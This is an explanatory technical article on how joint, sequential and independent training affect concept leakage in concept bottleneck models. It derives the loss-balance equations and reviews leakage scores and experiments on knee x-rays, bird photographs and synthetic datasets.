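# How joint, sequential and independent training change concept leakage in concept bottleneck models

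## Three ways to train a concept bottleneck model, and what leakage means

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, then predicts a label from those concept values alone. Systems for recognising faces and animals used this design in 2009, but end-to-end networks, which predict the label directly from the input, later became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for modern networks.

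One of their two examples is a knee x-ray. A radiologist who grades osteoarthritis looks for particular findings, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. Similarly, one part of the model turns the x-ray into values for ten clinical findings, and a second, much smaller part turns those values into a severity grade. If the radiologist thinks a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can correct that value and see how the grade changes, which an end-to-end network doesn't allow.

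All of this depends on the ten values representing only the ten findings, which they often don't. For example, the value labelled "bone spur" can also carry information about the severity grade that is unrelated to bone spurs. This is called concept leakage, and how much occurs depends a good deal on how the developer trains the two parts.

### The three training objectives

The input is $x$, the label is $y$, and the true concepts, meaning the values annotators assigned, are $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$. The concept encoder $g$ maps the input to concept outputs $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and the label head $f$ maps those outputs to a predicted label. The concept loss $L_C$ and the label loss $L_Y$ penalise errors in the concept outputs and the predicted label, respectively. Sums are over the training examples.

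Independent training fits each part separately to the annotations:

$$g = \arg\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \qquad f = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(c), y)$$

The head learns from true concepts and receives encoder outputs only at test time, when $g(x)$ takes the place of $c$.

Sequential training fits the encoder in exactly the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head to its outputs:

$$g = \arg\min_g \sum L_C(g(x), c), \qquad f = \arg\min_f \sum L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$$

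Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$f, g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum \big[\, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x), c) \,\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the concept-loss weight, which sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the objective becomes that of an ordinary end-to-end network. Koh and colleagues treat sequential training as the opposite limit, where $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

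| Training | What the head learns from | Does the label loss reach the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | No |
| Sequential | Outputs of a finished encoder | No |
| Joint | Outputs of an encoder still in training | Yes |

Independent and sequential training therefore produce the same encoder, which Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) write as $g_{\text{seq}} = g_{\text{ind}}$ in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. Consistent with this, Koh and colleagues measured average concept errors of 0.529 and 0.527 for the two schemes on the x-rays, and 0.034 for both on a set of bird photographs. Independent and sequential models differ only in the head. Only joint training rewards the encoder for putting label information into the concept outputs, and joint models leak most, though sequential models also leak.

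### What passes from the encoder to the head

For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder computes an unbounded score called a logit, $\ell$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, maps it to a number between 0 and 1 that works as a probability. The developer can pass on the logit (logit outputs), the probability (soft outputs) or the probability rounded to 0 or 1 (hard outputs).

The choice between hard, soft and logit outputs matters because soft and logit outputs preserve differences that hard outputs remove, and these differences can carry information other than the concept. For example, logits of 0.1 and 5 become probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.99, which both round to 1.

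The form of the outputs and the training scheme are separate choices, since an independently trained head can receive soft outputs at test time. Papers tend to bundle them, though. For example, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard" for independently trained models with binary outputs, and "soft" and "logit" for jointly trained ones.

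An intervention replaces a concept output with its true value at test time and recomputes the label. In the x-ray experiments of Koh and colleagues, correcting two of the ten findings cut the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. They stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a surgeon removed a bone spur.

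When concept outputs are logits, no finite value corresponds to "the concept is certainly present", because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. Koh and colleagues therefore substitute the 5th or 95th percentile of the logit's values on the training data. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue for a more fundamental problem in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*: if an output carries information beyond its concept, knowing the concept does not determine what the output should be.

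### The concept oracle, incomplete concept sets and the data

To judge whether a model predicts the label better than its concepts allow, Margeloiu and colleagues compare it with a concept oracle, a label head trained and tested on the true concepts. The independent model has the same head but receives the encoder's concept outputs at test time, so the whole difference between their errors comes from those outputs. On the x-rays, with all ten findings, the oracle's error was 0.16 and the independent model's was 0.44.

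The oracle also helps expose an incomplete concept set, one that does not determine the label as well as the input does. Almudévar and colleagues write incompleteness as $p(y \mid c) \neq p(y \mid c, x)$, meaning that someone who knew every concept in the set could still learn more about the label from the input.

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from five data sets.

- OAI: 36,369 knee x-rays of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The concepts are ten findings graded by radiologists, and the label is a four-level severity grade.
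- CUB: 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. Koh and colleagues cut the original 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to 112 yes-or-no concepts.
- TabularToy: a synthetic table with seven input columns computed from three hidden numbers. Each concept records whether one hidden number is positive, and the label records whether at least two are. It goes back to Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*.
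- dSprites: small black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, with five yes-or-no concepts about shape, size, rotation and position, and eight classes.
- 3dshapes: rendered scenes with a single object, with six yes-or-no concepts about colours, size, shape and orientation, and twelve classes.

The crowdworkers' annotations in CUB were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species, which affects many results. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, including one whose wings are out of sight. The true concepts therefore identify the species, and the oracle of Parisini and colleagues unsurprisingly scored 100% on them. An encoder can also predict the label for a hidden wing correctly by recognising the species. In OAI, by contrast, two x-rays with the same grade can have different findings.

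In the synthetic datasets, the rule that links concepts to the label is known exactly, so researchers can make a concept set incomplete on purpose. For example, they can drop the third concept from TabularToy. If the hidden numbers are independent, the two remaining concepts agree half the time, and together they determine the label. When they disagree, the label depends on the missing concept and the best possible head can only guess, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Parisini and colleagues measured 78.6% on their version, where the hidden numbers have a correlation of 0.25. On CUB, keeping 22 of the 112 concepts lowered the oracle's accuracy to 83.6%.

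### What counts as leakage

The usual definition of leakage uses mutual information. The entropy $H(y)$ measures how uncertain the label is before one knows anything about the example, and the mutual information $I(a; y)$ measures how much learning $a$ reduces that uncertainty on average. The mutual information is zero when $a$ and $y$ are independent, and it equals $H(y)$ when $a$ determines the label. A concept output leaks when it has more mutual information with the label than its true concept has, or more with another concept than the true concepts have with each other.

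Almudévar and colleagues define leakage differently, as any information about the input that remains in an output once its concept is known, formally $I(\hat{c}_j; x \mid c_j) > 0$. Under this definition, an output that also registers the brightness of the photograph leaks, even if brightness has no bearing on the species. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage more narrowly, as information about the label that the concept annotations do not contain. It tests for this by retraining the model on concept annotations shuffled across the images. The shuffled annotations are useless for predicting the label, so any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the annotations.

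Leakage can mislead someone who reads the concepts about what drove the prediction. Mahinpei and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data. Its value for "increased tremors" may predict the diagnosis very well even though tremor and diagnosis are barely related in the data, because the value carries other information. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training can push evidence of the spread into the value for, say, tumour grade. A doctor who then corrects the tumour grade unknowingly overwrites that evidence. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth keeping when the concept set is incomplete.

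### Scores for leakage, and whether the head uses it

Parisini and colleagues turned the definition into two scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares each output with its true concept as a source of information about the label. Write $u(a) = I(a; y)/H(y)$ for the share of the uncertainty about the label that $a$ removes. Then:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\; u(\hat{c}_i) - u(c_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{CTL} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{CTL}_i$$

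The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts, and its overall value is the average over all pairs. Write $r(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$ for the mutual information of two variables, scaled by their entropies. Then:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because it points to badly learned concepts. Because the scores measure a net difference, an output that has lost some information about its own concept and gained as much about the label from elsewhere would score zero.

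A third score concerns the head. The intervention score is the oracle's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own head when it receives all the true concepts:

$$S_{int} = \mathrm{acc}(f_{\text{oracle}}(c)) - \mathrm{acc}(f(c))$$

A large value means that the head depends on something in the encoder's outputs that the true concepts lack.

A small example, with invented outputs, brings out the difference. Let two concepts be independent coin flips, and let the label be 1 if at least one of them is present. Suppose an encoder produces these soft outputs:

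| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $y$ | $\hat{c}_1$ | $\hat{c}_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every output rounds to the right value, so concept accuracy is perfect. But $\hat{c}_1$ alone determines the label, since $y = 1$ whenever $\hat{c}_1$ is above 0.25. The true concept $c_1$ removes only 38% of the uncertainty about the label, while the output removes all of it, which gives a CTL of 0.62. The ICL is 0.67, although the concepts are unrelated. The concept set is complete, so the two outputs together contain no more information about the label than the two concepts together. CTL still detects leakage because it compares one output with one concept.

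A head that predicts 1 whenever $\hat{c}_1$ exceeds 0.25 is always right on the encoder's outputs. Given the true concepts, it fails in the second row, so its accuracy drops to 75% and $S_{int}$ is 0.25. A head that predicts 1 whenever either output exceeds 0.5 is also always right, but it ignores the leaked information, and its $S_{int}$ is zero. The encoder's outputs and their leakage scores are the same for both heads.

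For any model, we can therefore ask what extra information its concept outputs contain and whether its head uses that information. CTL and ICL help answer the first question, and $S_{int}$ helps answer the second. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that no property of the concept outputs alone can guarantee that interventions will work, because that also depends on the head. In practice, extra information and its use tend to occur together. Across eight data settings, Parisini and colleagues found correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 between CTL and $S_{int}$ in jointly trained models. They also warn that although poor performance under intervention is a sure sign of leakage, good performance does not rule it out.

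Low leakage scores can mislead as well. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and only 0.002 for an energy-based variant. The variant scores low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

For independent training, the two questions can have different answers. The head is the oracle by construction, so $S_{int}$ is zero whatever the encoder does. But the encoder is the same as the sequential model's, so if both models pass soft outputs to their heads, they have exactly the same CTL and ICL.

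## Joint training: how the label loss reshapes concept outputs

In joint training, the concept loss pulls each concept output towards its annotation, while the label loss pulls it towards whatever value improves the head's prediction. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, a short calculation gives the output value at which the two pulls balance.

### Where the two losses balance

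Take one concept and one input, and let $p$ be the probability that the concept is present given that input. It can lie well between 0 and 1, for example when a bird's wing is out of sight. The encoder produces a logit $\ell$, which corresponds to the output $q = \sigma(\ell)$. Averaged over the annotations that such inputs receive, the concept loss is

$$L_C = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)/\big(q(1-q)\big)$, and the derivative of the sigmoid is $q(1-q)$. Multiplying the two gives

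$$\frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \ell} = q - p$$

In sequential and independent training nothing else acts on the encoder, so the logit comes to rest where $q = p$. Joint training adds the label loss, and the logit comes to rest where the two derivatives cancel:

$$\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \ell} + \lambda\,(q - p) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q - p = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \ell}$$

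So the output equals the concept's probability only when the gradient of the label loss with respect to the concept's logit is zero. Suppose a photograph makes black wings 70% likely, $\lambda$ is 1, and this gradient is −0.1, meaning that a higher logit would improve the species prediction. The output then settles at 0.8, and the extra 0.1 comes from the label loss rather than from evidence about the wings.

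The label gradient depends on the head. With two species and a linear head that gives this logit the weight $w$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \ell} = w\,\big(\hat{y} - P(y = 1 \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the probability the head assigns to the species coded as 1. The gradient vanishes if the head ignores the output, or if its prediction is already as good as the input allows. An incomplete concept set tends to keep the gradient alive, because outputs that stay at $q = p$ usually leave the head with errors that the input could resolve. The head also adapts during training. If the logits for one species happen to run slightly lower than for the other, the head can start to use the difference. That increases $w$, and a larger $w$ widens the difference further.

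The calculation assumes that the encoder can set each output freely for each input. Real encoders can't, because the same parameters produce the outputs for every image. The two losses therefore balance only on average across images, and only for the output changes that those parameters can produce. Also, a photograph usually occurs only once in the training data, so its target $p$ is just its annotation, 0 or 1. For these reasons, the equation predicts the direction of the distortion more reliably than its exact size.

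For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used squared error instead of cross-entropy. The same steps then give

$$\hat{c} - \mathbb{E}[c \mid x] = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat{c}}$$

so the output moves away from the expected value of the finding for the same reason. Koh and colleagues regarded this freedom as an advantage of joint training, since it lets the model refine its version of the concepts to predict the label better.

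Some developers now block the label gradient. *AC-MIL* (2026), a model that grades the quality of heart MRI scans, places a stop-gradient after its predefined concepts, which passes their values forward to the classifier but blocks gradients from flowing back. The protection is partial because the model also has a branch without concept labels, and the label loss still updates the feature extractor shared by all the concepts through that branch.

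### A concept that is always present

An invented example shows how easily a concept output can carry the label. Suppose every photograph in a data set shows a bird with a visible beak, and the concept is "beak visible". The label is the species, which is A for half the birds and B for the other half. The true concept value is the same for every bird, so it contains no information about the species.

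Now suppose the encoder outputs a logit of 5 for species A and 10 for species B, and the head computes the log-odds of species B as $2(\ell - 7.85)$.

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 10 |
| Probability of the concept | 0.9933 | 0.99995 |
| Concept loss | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| Head's probability for the right species | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Label loss | 0.003 | 0.013 |

Concept accuracy is 100%, the concept loss is close to zero, and the head identifies every bird from the size of the logit. If both species had a logit of 10, the head could do no better than chance, and its label loss would be $\log 2$, or 0.693. The difference between the logits lowers the average label loss by about 0.68 and raises the average concept loss by only 0.003. It would lower the total loss unless $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss relative to the label loss, were above about 200. Koh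 and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for the x-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for the birds.

The balance condition holds here for species A. With $\lambda = 1$, the concept loss pushes the concept logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.0067, and the label loss pushes it down with a gradient of the same size. For species B, both losses push the logit up, so it keeps rising slowly until training stops.

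Intervening on this model lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%, even though its concept predictions were already correct. Under the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, setting the concept to "present" gives it a logit of 10. When a user confirms that the beak is visible, the model therefore classifies every bird of species A as species B.

The trick depends on whether the head receives logits or probabilities. As probabilities, the two values differ by less than 0.007, so a linear head would need a weight of about 1,500 instead of 2 to separate the species equally well. The encoder could spread the probabilities further apart, say to 0.7 and 0.99, but the concept loss for species A would then rise to 0.36. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the bird photographs with probabilities instead of logits, the error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspect that the sigmoid makes optimisation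 harder. The error could also have risen because probabilities leave less room for label information, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Hard outputs block this route, since both logits round to 1, but they don't remove the label gradient. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a joint objective for hard outputs in which the label loss averages the head's predictions over all combinations of zeros and ones, weighted by the encoder's probabilities. The encoder can still improve the label prediction by shifting those probabilities, but to encode species A it would have to mark the beak as missing some of the time, which the concept loss penalises heavily. The paper's comparison suggests that probabilities often add little. Soft models score 67.5% on CUB, compared with 67.3% for hard models, and 39.3% compared with 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small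 everyday images in 100 classes.

### One concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues tested how much information a single output can carry in practice by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept on the x-rays. For each of the ten clinical findings, they trained a joint, a sequential and an independent model, each with that finding as its only concept, and compared them with an oracle that received the finding's true value. They kept $\lambda = 1$ and averaged over five random initialisations. The table gives the root mean square error in the severity grade.

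| Finding | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Concept oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
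| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With one finding, the joint models' errors range from 0.44 to 0.50, against 0.56 to 0.76 for sequential models, 0.58 to 0.79 for independent models and 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. A joint model with one finding therefore predicts the grade much better than the finding itself allows. The choice of finding also has little effect on the joint model's error, which is lowest with Finding 10, even though that finding is among the least useful to the oracle.

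The bottom row supports the same conclusion. Using all ten findings instead of the best single one cuts the oracle's error from 0.59 to 0.16, but the joint model's only from 0.44 to 0.42. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, an end-to-end network with no concept loss had an error of 0.441. The single output in a joint model thus seems to contain nearly all the information about the grade that the network can extract. This is possible because the output is an unbounded number, while the finding takes only a few values.

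The sequential models beat the oracle on nine of the ten findings, but by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the joint models. This is strong evidence that joint training causes leakage, because the schemes share the same data, findings and bottleneck size. Margeloiu and colleagues report only the error in the grade for these models, so we can't tell how far the joint outputs drifted from the findings they were supposed to represent.

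With the full set of concepts, joint and sequential training both reach a total error of 0.42 on the x-rays, so this measure can't separate them. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore also tested whether the heads depend on the same concepts as the oracle. On CUB, they computed concept importances with Integrated Gradients, which attributes a prediction to its inputs by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline. They then used $R^2$ to measure how well one model's importances account for another's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. $R^2$ was 0.47 between the sequential model and the oracle, 0.24 between the joint model and the oracle, and 0.07 between the joint and sequential models.

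The ranking fits the account of leakage, but the absolute values are hard to interpret. The 112 bird concepts overlap heavily, so two heads could weigh them differently and still make the same predictions. The comparison also lacks a baseline, such as two oracles trained from different random seeds. Espinosa Zarlenga later reported such a baseline for a different measure, on CUB with 22 concepts. Two independent models with different seeds shared on average 4.45 of the five most important concepts for each species, while a jointly trained model with 500 extra unlabelled outputs shared only 2.01 with an independent one. Random variation between heads can therefore be small, though the extra outputs make that joint model unusually leaky.

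Margeloiu and colleagues contradict themselves about interventions. In the text, they cite Koh and colleagues as showing that interventions work worse on joint and sequential models than on independent ones, but their caption for the accompanying plot, which they took from the same source, states the reverse. The original results support the text. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten findings with their true values, the independent model had the lowest error, and interventions on the bird photographs also helped the independent model most.

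Leakage is only part of the reason. An independent head is trained on true concepts, so replacing the encoder's outputs with true concepts gives it the kind of input it was trained on. A joint head has only received the encoder's outputs, which are distributed differently from true concepts even without leakage. On the bird photographs, the percentile rule adds another mismatch. Koh and colleagues found that interventions worked better on the joint model whose head received probabilities, which doesn't need that rule.

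### A missing concept

The x-ray experiment shows that label information gets into the concept outputs, but it doesn't identify that information. Mahinpei and colleagues could identify it on TabularToy, where the label indicates whether at least two of three concepts are present. They drew the hidden numbers independently, trained joint models on 2,000 examples and tested them on 1,000.

One model had all three concepts, and a second had only the first two. Mahinpei and colleagues report the AUC for the label predictions, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

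A network trained on the true values of the two known concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, the highest any head can achieve from those values. Half the positive examples have both concepts and half have one, while half the negative examples have one and half have neither. A quarter of positive-negative pairs are therefore tied, which lowers the maximum AUC from 1 to 0.875. The joint model with the same two concepts reached 0.999.

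The joint model's accuracy was above 90% when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less. Mahinpei and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of about 83%, which they calculate by treating two known concepts out of three as two thirds of the information. The correct ceiling is 75%, which matches the accuracy of the network given the true concepts, so the joint model exceeds the ceiling by more than they thought.

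Each output was scored on how well it ranks examples by each of the three concepts, to find out what it contained. The concepts are independent, so an output that represents only its own concept should score about 0.5 on the other two.

| Model | Output for | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts | Concept 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| | Concept 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
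| | Concept 3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Concept 3 missing | Concept 1 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Concept 2 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

In the second model, both outputs predict the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, which is close to the most they could achieve while still representing their own concepts. Suppose an output ranks every example that has its own concept above every example that lacks it. In half of the pairs that the AUC compares, the two examples differ in that concept, so only half of these pairs are ordered correctly for the missing concept. The remaining pairs can all be ordered correctly, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.75$. The outputs therefore seem to contain the missing concept almost completely, as small differences among examples that share the same value of the named concept.

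The model with all three concepts also leaks, although its head could predict the label perfectly from the concepts alone. An output that ranked examples first by its own concept and then by the label would score 0.625 on each of the other concepts, close to the 0.63 to 0.67 in the table. A complete concept set makes leakage unnecessary for predicting the label, but the outputs are still imperfect during training and the label gradient still acts on them. Mahinpei and colleagues give no figures for a sequential model on these data, so joint training may not cause all of this smaller effect.

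A third model added an unlabelled output to the two known concepts, so that the missing concept could be represented separately. The known outputs improved, but they still predicted the missing concept at 0.68 and 0.69. The additional output scored $0.4 \pm 0.4$, so it did not predict the missing concept consistently across runs. An average near 0.5 can hide how much information the output carried in each run, because no annotation fixes the direction of an unlabelled output, and one that ranks examples in exactly the reverse order is as informative as one that ranks them correctly.

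Evidence from photographs is less clear. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model with several label heads trained together on nested subsets of the CUB concepts. With 16 concepts, an ordinary joint model reached 65.84% accuracy and the corresponding nested head reached 63.24%. The paper attributes the gap to the ordinary model's greater freedom to distort its few concepts. But a sequential version of the nested model, whose encoder receives no label gradient, reached 72.09% with 16 concepts. That version should have had the lowest accuracy if distorted concepts were the main source of accuracy in these experiments.

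Interventions show the difference between complete and incomplete concept sets more clearly. Espinosa Zarlenga found that when joint models with logit outputs had only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, correcting those concepts no longer improved label accuracy. Models with the complete set did not necessarily have this problem. We would expect this if the outputs for the 22 concepts also carried label information that the 90 missing concepts would have provided, because each correction would then overwrite information the head needs.

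### Whether one model can use another's leakage

An informal experiment on CUB, posted on an online forum as work in progress, suggests that leaked information often takes a form shared across models rather than one specific to a single encoder and its head.

The experiment used the annotations for individual photographs instead of the majority values, which makes the task harder and lets leakage improve accuracy more. Joint models identified about 70% of the birds and sequential models about 40%. When the heads received true concepts instead of predicted ones, accuracy was about 15% for joint models, 30% for sequential models and 50% for independent models.

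The author then trained two joint models separately and passed the concept outputs of one to the head of the other. That head predicted the species nearly as well from these outputs as from those of its own encoder. When the author continued training with the outputs swapped half the time, the accuracy curves barely changed. The concept outputs of the two models contained similar additional information in similar places.

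Both models had started from the same network, pretrained on a large collection of images. Leakage did not transfer this way between models trained from scratch. Among pretrained models, it still transferred when the concept layers had new starting values, but the transfer weakened when one model used dropout (which randomly switches off units during training) and was poor when the two models had very different concept-loss weights.

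A further result may explain part of the overlap. A sequential model's head predicted the species better from a joint encoder's outputs than from its own encoder's, even though it had never received a joint encoder's outputs before. So at least some of the added information must be in a form that an ordinary head can already use. The joint encoder may recognise the species and then raise the outputs for its typical attributes, whether or not they appear in the annotation for that photograph. This would help any head that has learned which attributes belong to which species.

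The joint outputs also differed most from the sequential ones for concepts with low entropy, meaning attributes that are almost always absent or present. This relationship varied in strength between models, but it is consistent with the beak example. Such an attribute is easy to predict and provides little information to the head, so its output has room for other information.

If each encoder and head shared a private code, training heads on the outputs of several encoders might remove leakage by making the code useless. In a test of this idea, training on mixed outputs from pairs of models gave no better combination of accuracy and performance under intervention than ordinary joint training. With 82% to 98% accuracy, a small classifier could also identify which of two encoders had produced a set of outputs, so a head can learn separate rules for each. All of these findings come from one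 data set and mostly one architecture.

### When joint training leaks little

Joint training doesn't always produce much leakage. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) applies concept bottlenecks to agents that learn to play simple video games together, such as one where they prepare soup in a shared kitchen. Each agent first predicts concepts, including the players' positions and what they are carrying, and then chooses an action from those predictions. The game supplies the true concept values. Training is joint, and a loss based on the game's rewards replaces the label loss.

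Grupen looked for leakage in two ways. In a basic version of the kitchen game, he compared jointly trained agents with agents that used a stop-gradient to keep the reward loss from influencing their concept predictions. This approximates sequential training. Both kinds of agent earned similar rewards. In another game, where agents clean up pollution and gather apples, he replaced all the concept predictions with their true values at every step. Average reward fell only slightly over 100 test runs with each of five random seeds. Grupen concludes that some leakage may be present but the agents mostly predict the concepts faithfully.

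The balance equation may explain this. With a suitably small $\lambda$, the agents did as well as agents without a bottleneck, which Grupen takes as evidence that the concepts are sufficient for playing the games. If an agent can choose good actions from accurate concepts, distorting the concepts would improve its play little, so the gradient of the reward loss with respect to them should be small. The x-ray models with one finding and the synthetic model with a missing concept did not have sufficient concepts for their tasks, so distorting them could reduce the label loss more.

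These tests could have missed some leakage, however. The basic kitchen is easy enough for agents to master without cooperating, so leaking may not have been able to increase the reward of jointly trained agents. The replacement test used a different game and, like $S_{int}$, can detect only leakage that the agents rely on. Mahinpei and colleagues examined the concept outputs directly, which Grupen did not do, and found them impure even with a complete concept set.

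## How the weight on the concept loss changes leakage

Raising $\lambda$ reduces leakage in practice, but only up to a point. By the balance equation, the distortion of an output equals the label gradient divided by $\lambda$, so a large enough $\lambda$ would make the distortion negligible if the gradient stayed fixed. One reason for the limit is that when the outputs carry a fainter signal, the head can learn larger weights, which increase the gradient again.

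### The two limits

At $\lambda = 0$, joint training is ordinary end-to-end training, and nothing ties the value labelled "bone spur" to bone spurs.

The other limit that Koh and colleagues name, where a very large $\lambda$ gives sequential training, holds only under a condition. Let $m$ be the lowest concept loss that any encoder can reach, and let $g^*$ be any encoder that reaches it. Joint training minimises the total loss, so its solution $(f_\lambda, g_\lambda)$ does at least as well as $g^*$ combined with any head $f$:

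$$L_Y(f_\lambda, g_\lambda) + \lambda L_C(g_\lambda) \;\le\; L_Y(f, g^*) + \lambda m$$

The concept loss of $g_\lambda$ can't be lower than $m$, so its label loss can't be higher than that of $g^*$ with any head. The label loss can't be negative either, so

$$L_C(g_\lambda) - m \;\le\; \frac{L_Y(f, g^*)}{\lambda}$$

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ grows. In the limit, joint training therefore picks, from all the encoders that fit the concepts equally well, the one that is most useful for predicting the label. Sequential training ends with whichever of these encoders the optimiser happens to reach, and the label has no influence on the choice. The two schemes agree only if the concept loss leaves nothing to choose.

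How much room the concept loss leaves for leakage depends on the type of loss and the form of the concept outputs. With squared error, two encoders that fit every annotation exactly produce the same outputs on the training data, so a given label predictor has the same label loss with either one. Cross-entropy with logit outputs leaves much more room, because the loss flattens as a logit moves in the right direction and never quite reaches zero.

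In the bird model with the beak concept, for example, logits of 5 and 10 stop lowering the total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 200, but the encoder can raise both logits by 10 and the head can move its threshold to match. The average concept loss then drops to about 0.00000015, so even a $\lambda$ of 100,000 adds only 0.015 to the total loss, while the trick still lowers the label loss by 0.68. The logits need to grow only with the logarithm of $\lambda$, so this leak can lower the total loss at any finite $\lambda$.

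This does not work in practice if the head receives probabilities. At logits of 15 and 20, a linear head would need a weight of roughly 33 million to separate the species equally well, and limited training time and penalties on large weights prevent that. These limits also restrain logit models somewhat, since real training stops well short of the minimum.

### A small weight on the x-rays

Koh and colleagues tested a low weight by training a control with $\lambda = 0.01$ on the x-rays, alongside their main joint model with $\lambda = 1$. Replacing concept outputs with their true values lowered the main model's error in the grade but slightly raised the control's. The control's head had evidently learned to use information in the ten concept outputs other than the findings.

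The lower weight must account for the reversal, because it is the only difference between the two models. The mismatch between true concepts and the outputs a joint head has trained on can't explain it, because that mismatch also affects the main joint model, which interventions still improved.

### From low to high weights

Parisini and colleagues trained models on two yes-or-no concepts, with a label that is 1 if at least one is present, and plotted the outputs for the first concept. A hard model's outputs clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a few uncertain cases near 0.5. In a joint soft model with a concept-loss weight of $\lambda = 1$, the clusters split further according to the second concept and the label. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the outputs were distributed more like the label than the concept. Leakage therefore grew as the weight fell, even though the two concepts fully determine the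 label.

They then measured the effect on TabularToy, dSprites, 3dshapes, CUB and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts and a label of benign or malignant. They trained joint soft and logit models at low, intermediate and high values of the weight $\lambda$, and repeated the training on five splits of the data. The lowest weight was 0.001 or 0.01 and the highest was 1 or 10, depending on the data set. The leakage scores, CTL and ICL, fell as $\lambda$ rose.

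However, the scores levelled off above zero, at a minimum that differed between kinds of model. Some of the remaining leakage may not come from the label loss. As $\lambda$ grows, each output in the balance equation moves towards the probability of its concept given the input, and that probability can contain more information than a yes or a no.

Training became unreliable above a $\lambda$ of about 10. Some models learned the label poorly. In one setting, only three of five runs reached an accuracy above 90% at each of $\lambda = 10$, 20 and 50. In other models, including soft models on 3dshapes, leakage rose again to well above its minimum. The balance equation predicts neither problem, which suggests that the cause was failed optimisation, not an objective that rewards leakage at high weights. Parisini and colleagues conclude that each kind of model has its own useful range of $\lambda$,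 and that developers can find it by tracking CTL and ICL.

When the concept-loss weight $\lambda$ was low, soft and logit models leaked about equally. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage less in logit models, and their minimum leakage was significantly higher. We would expect this if a strong concept loss pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 but allows logits to keep growing.

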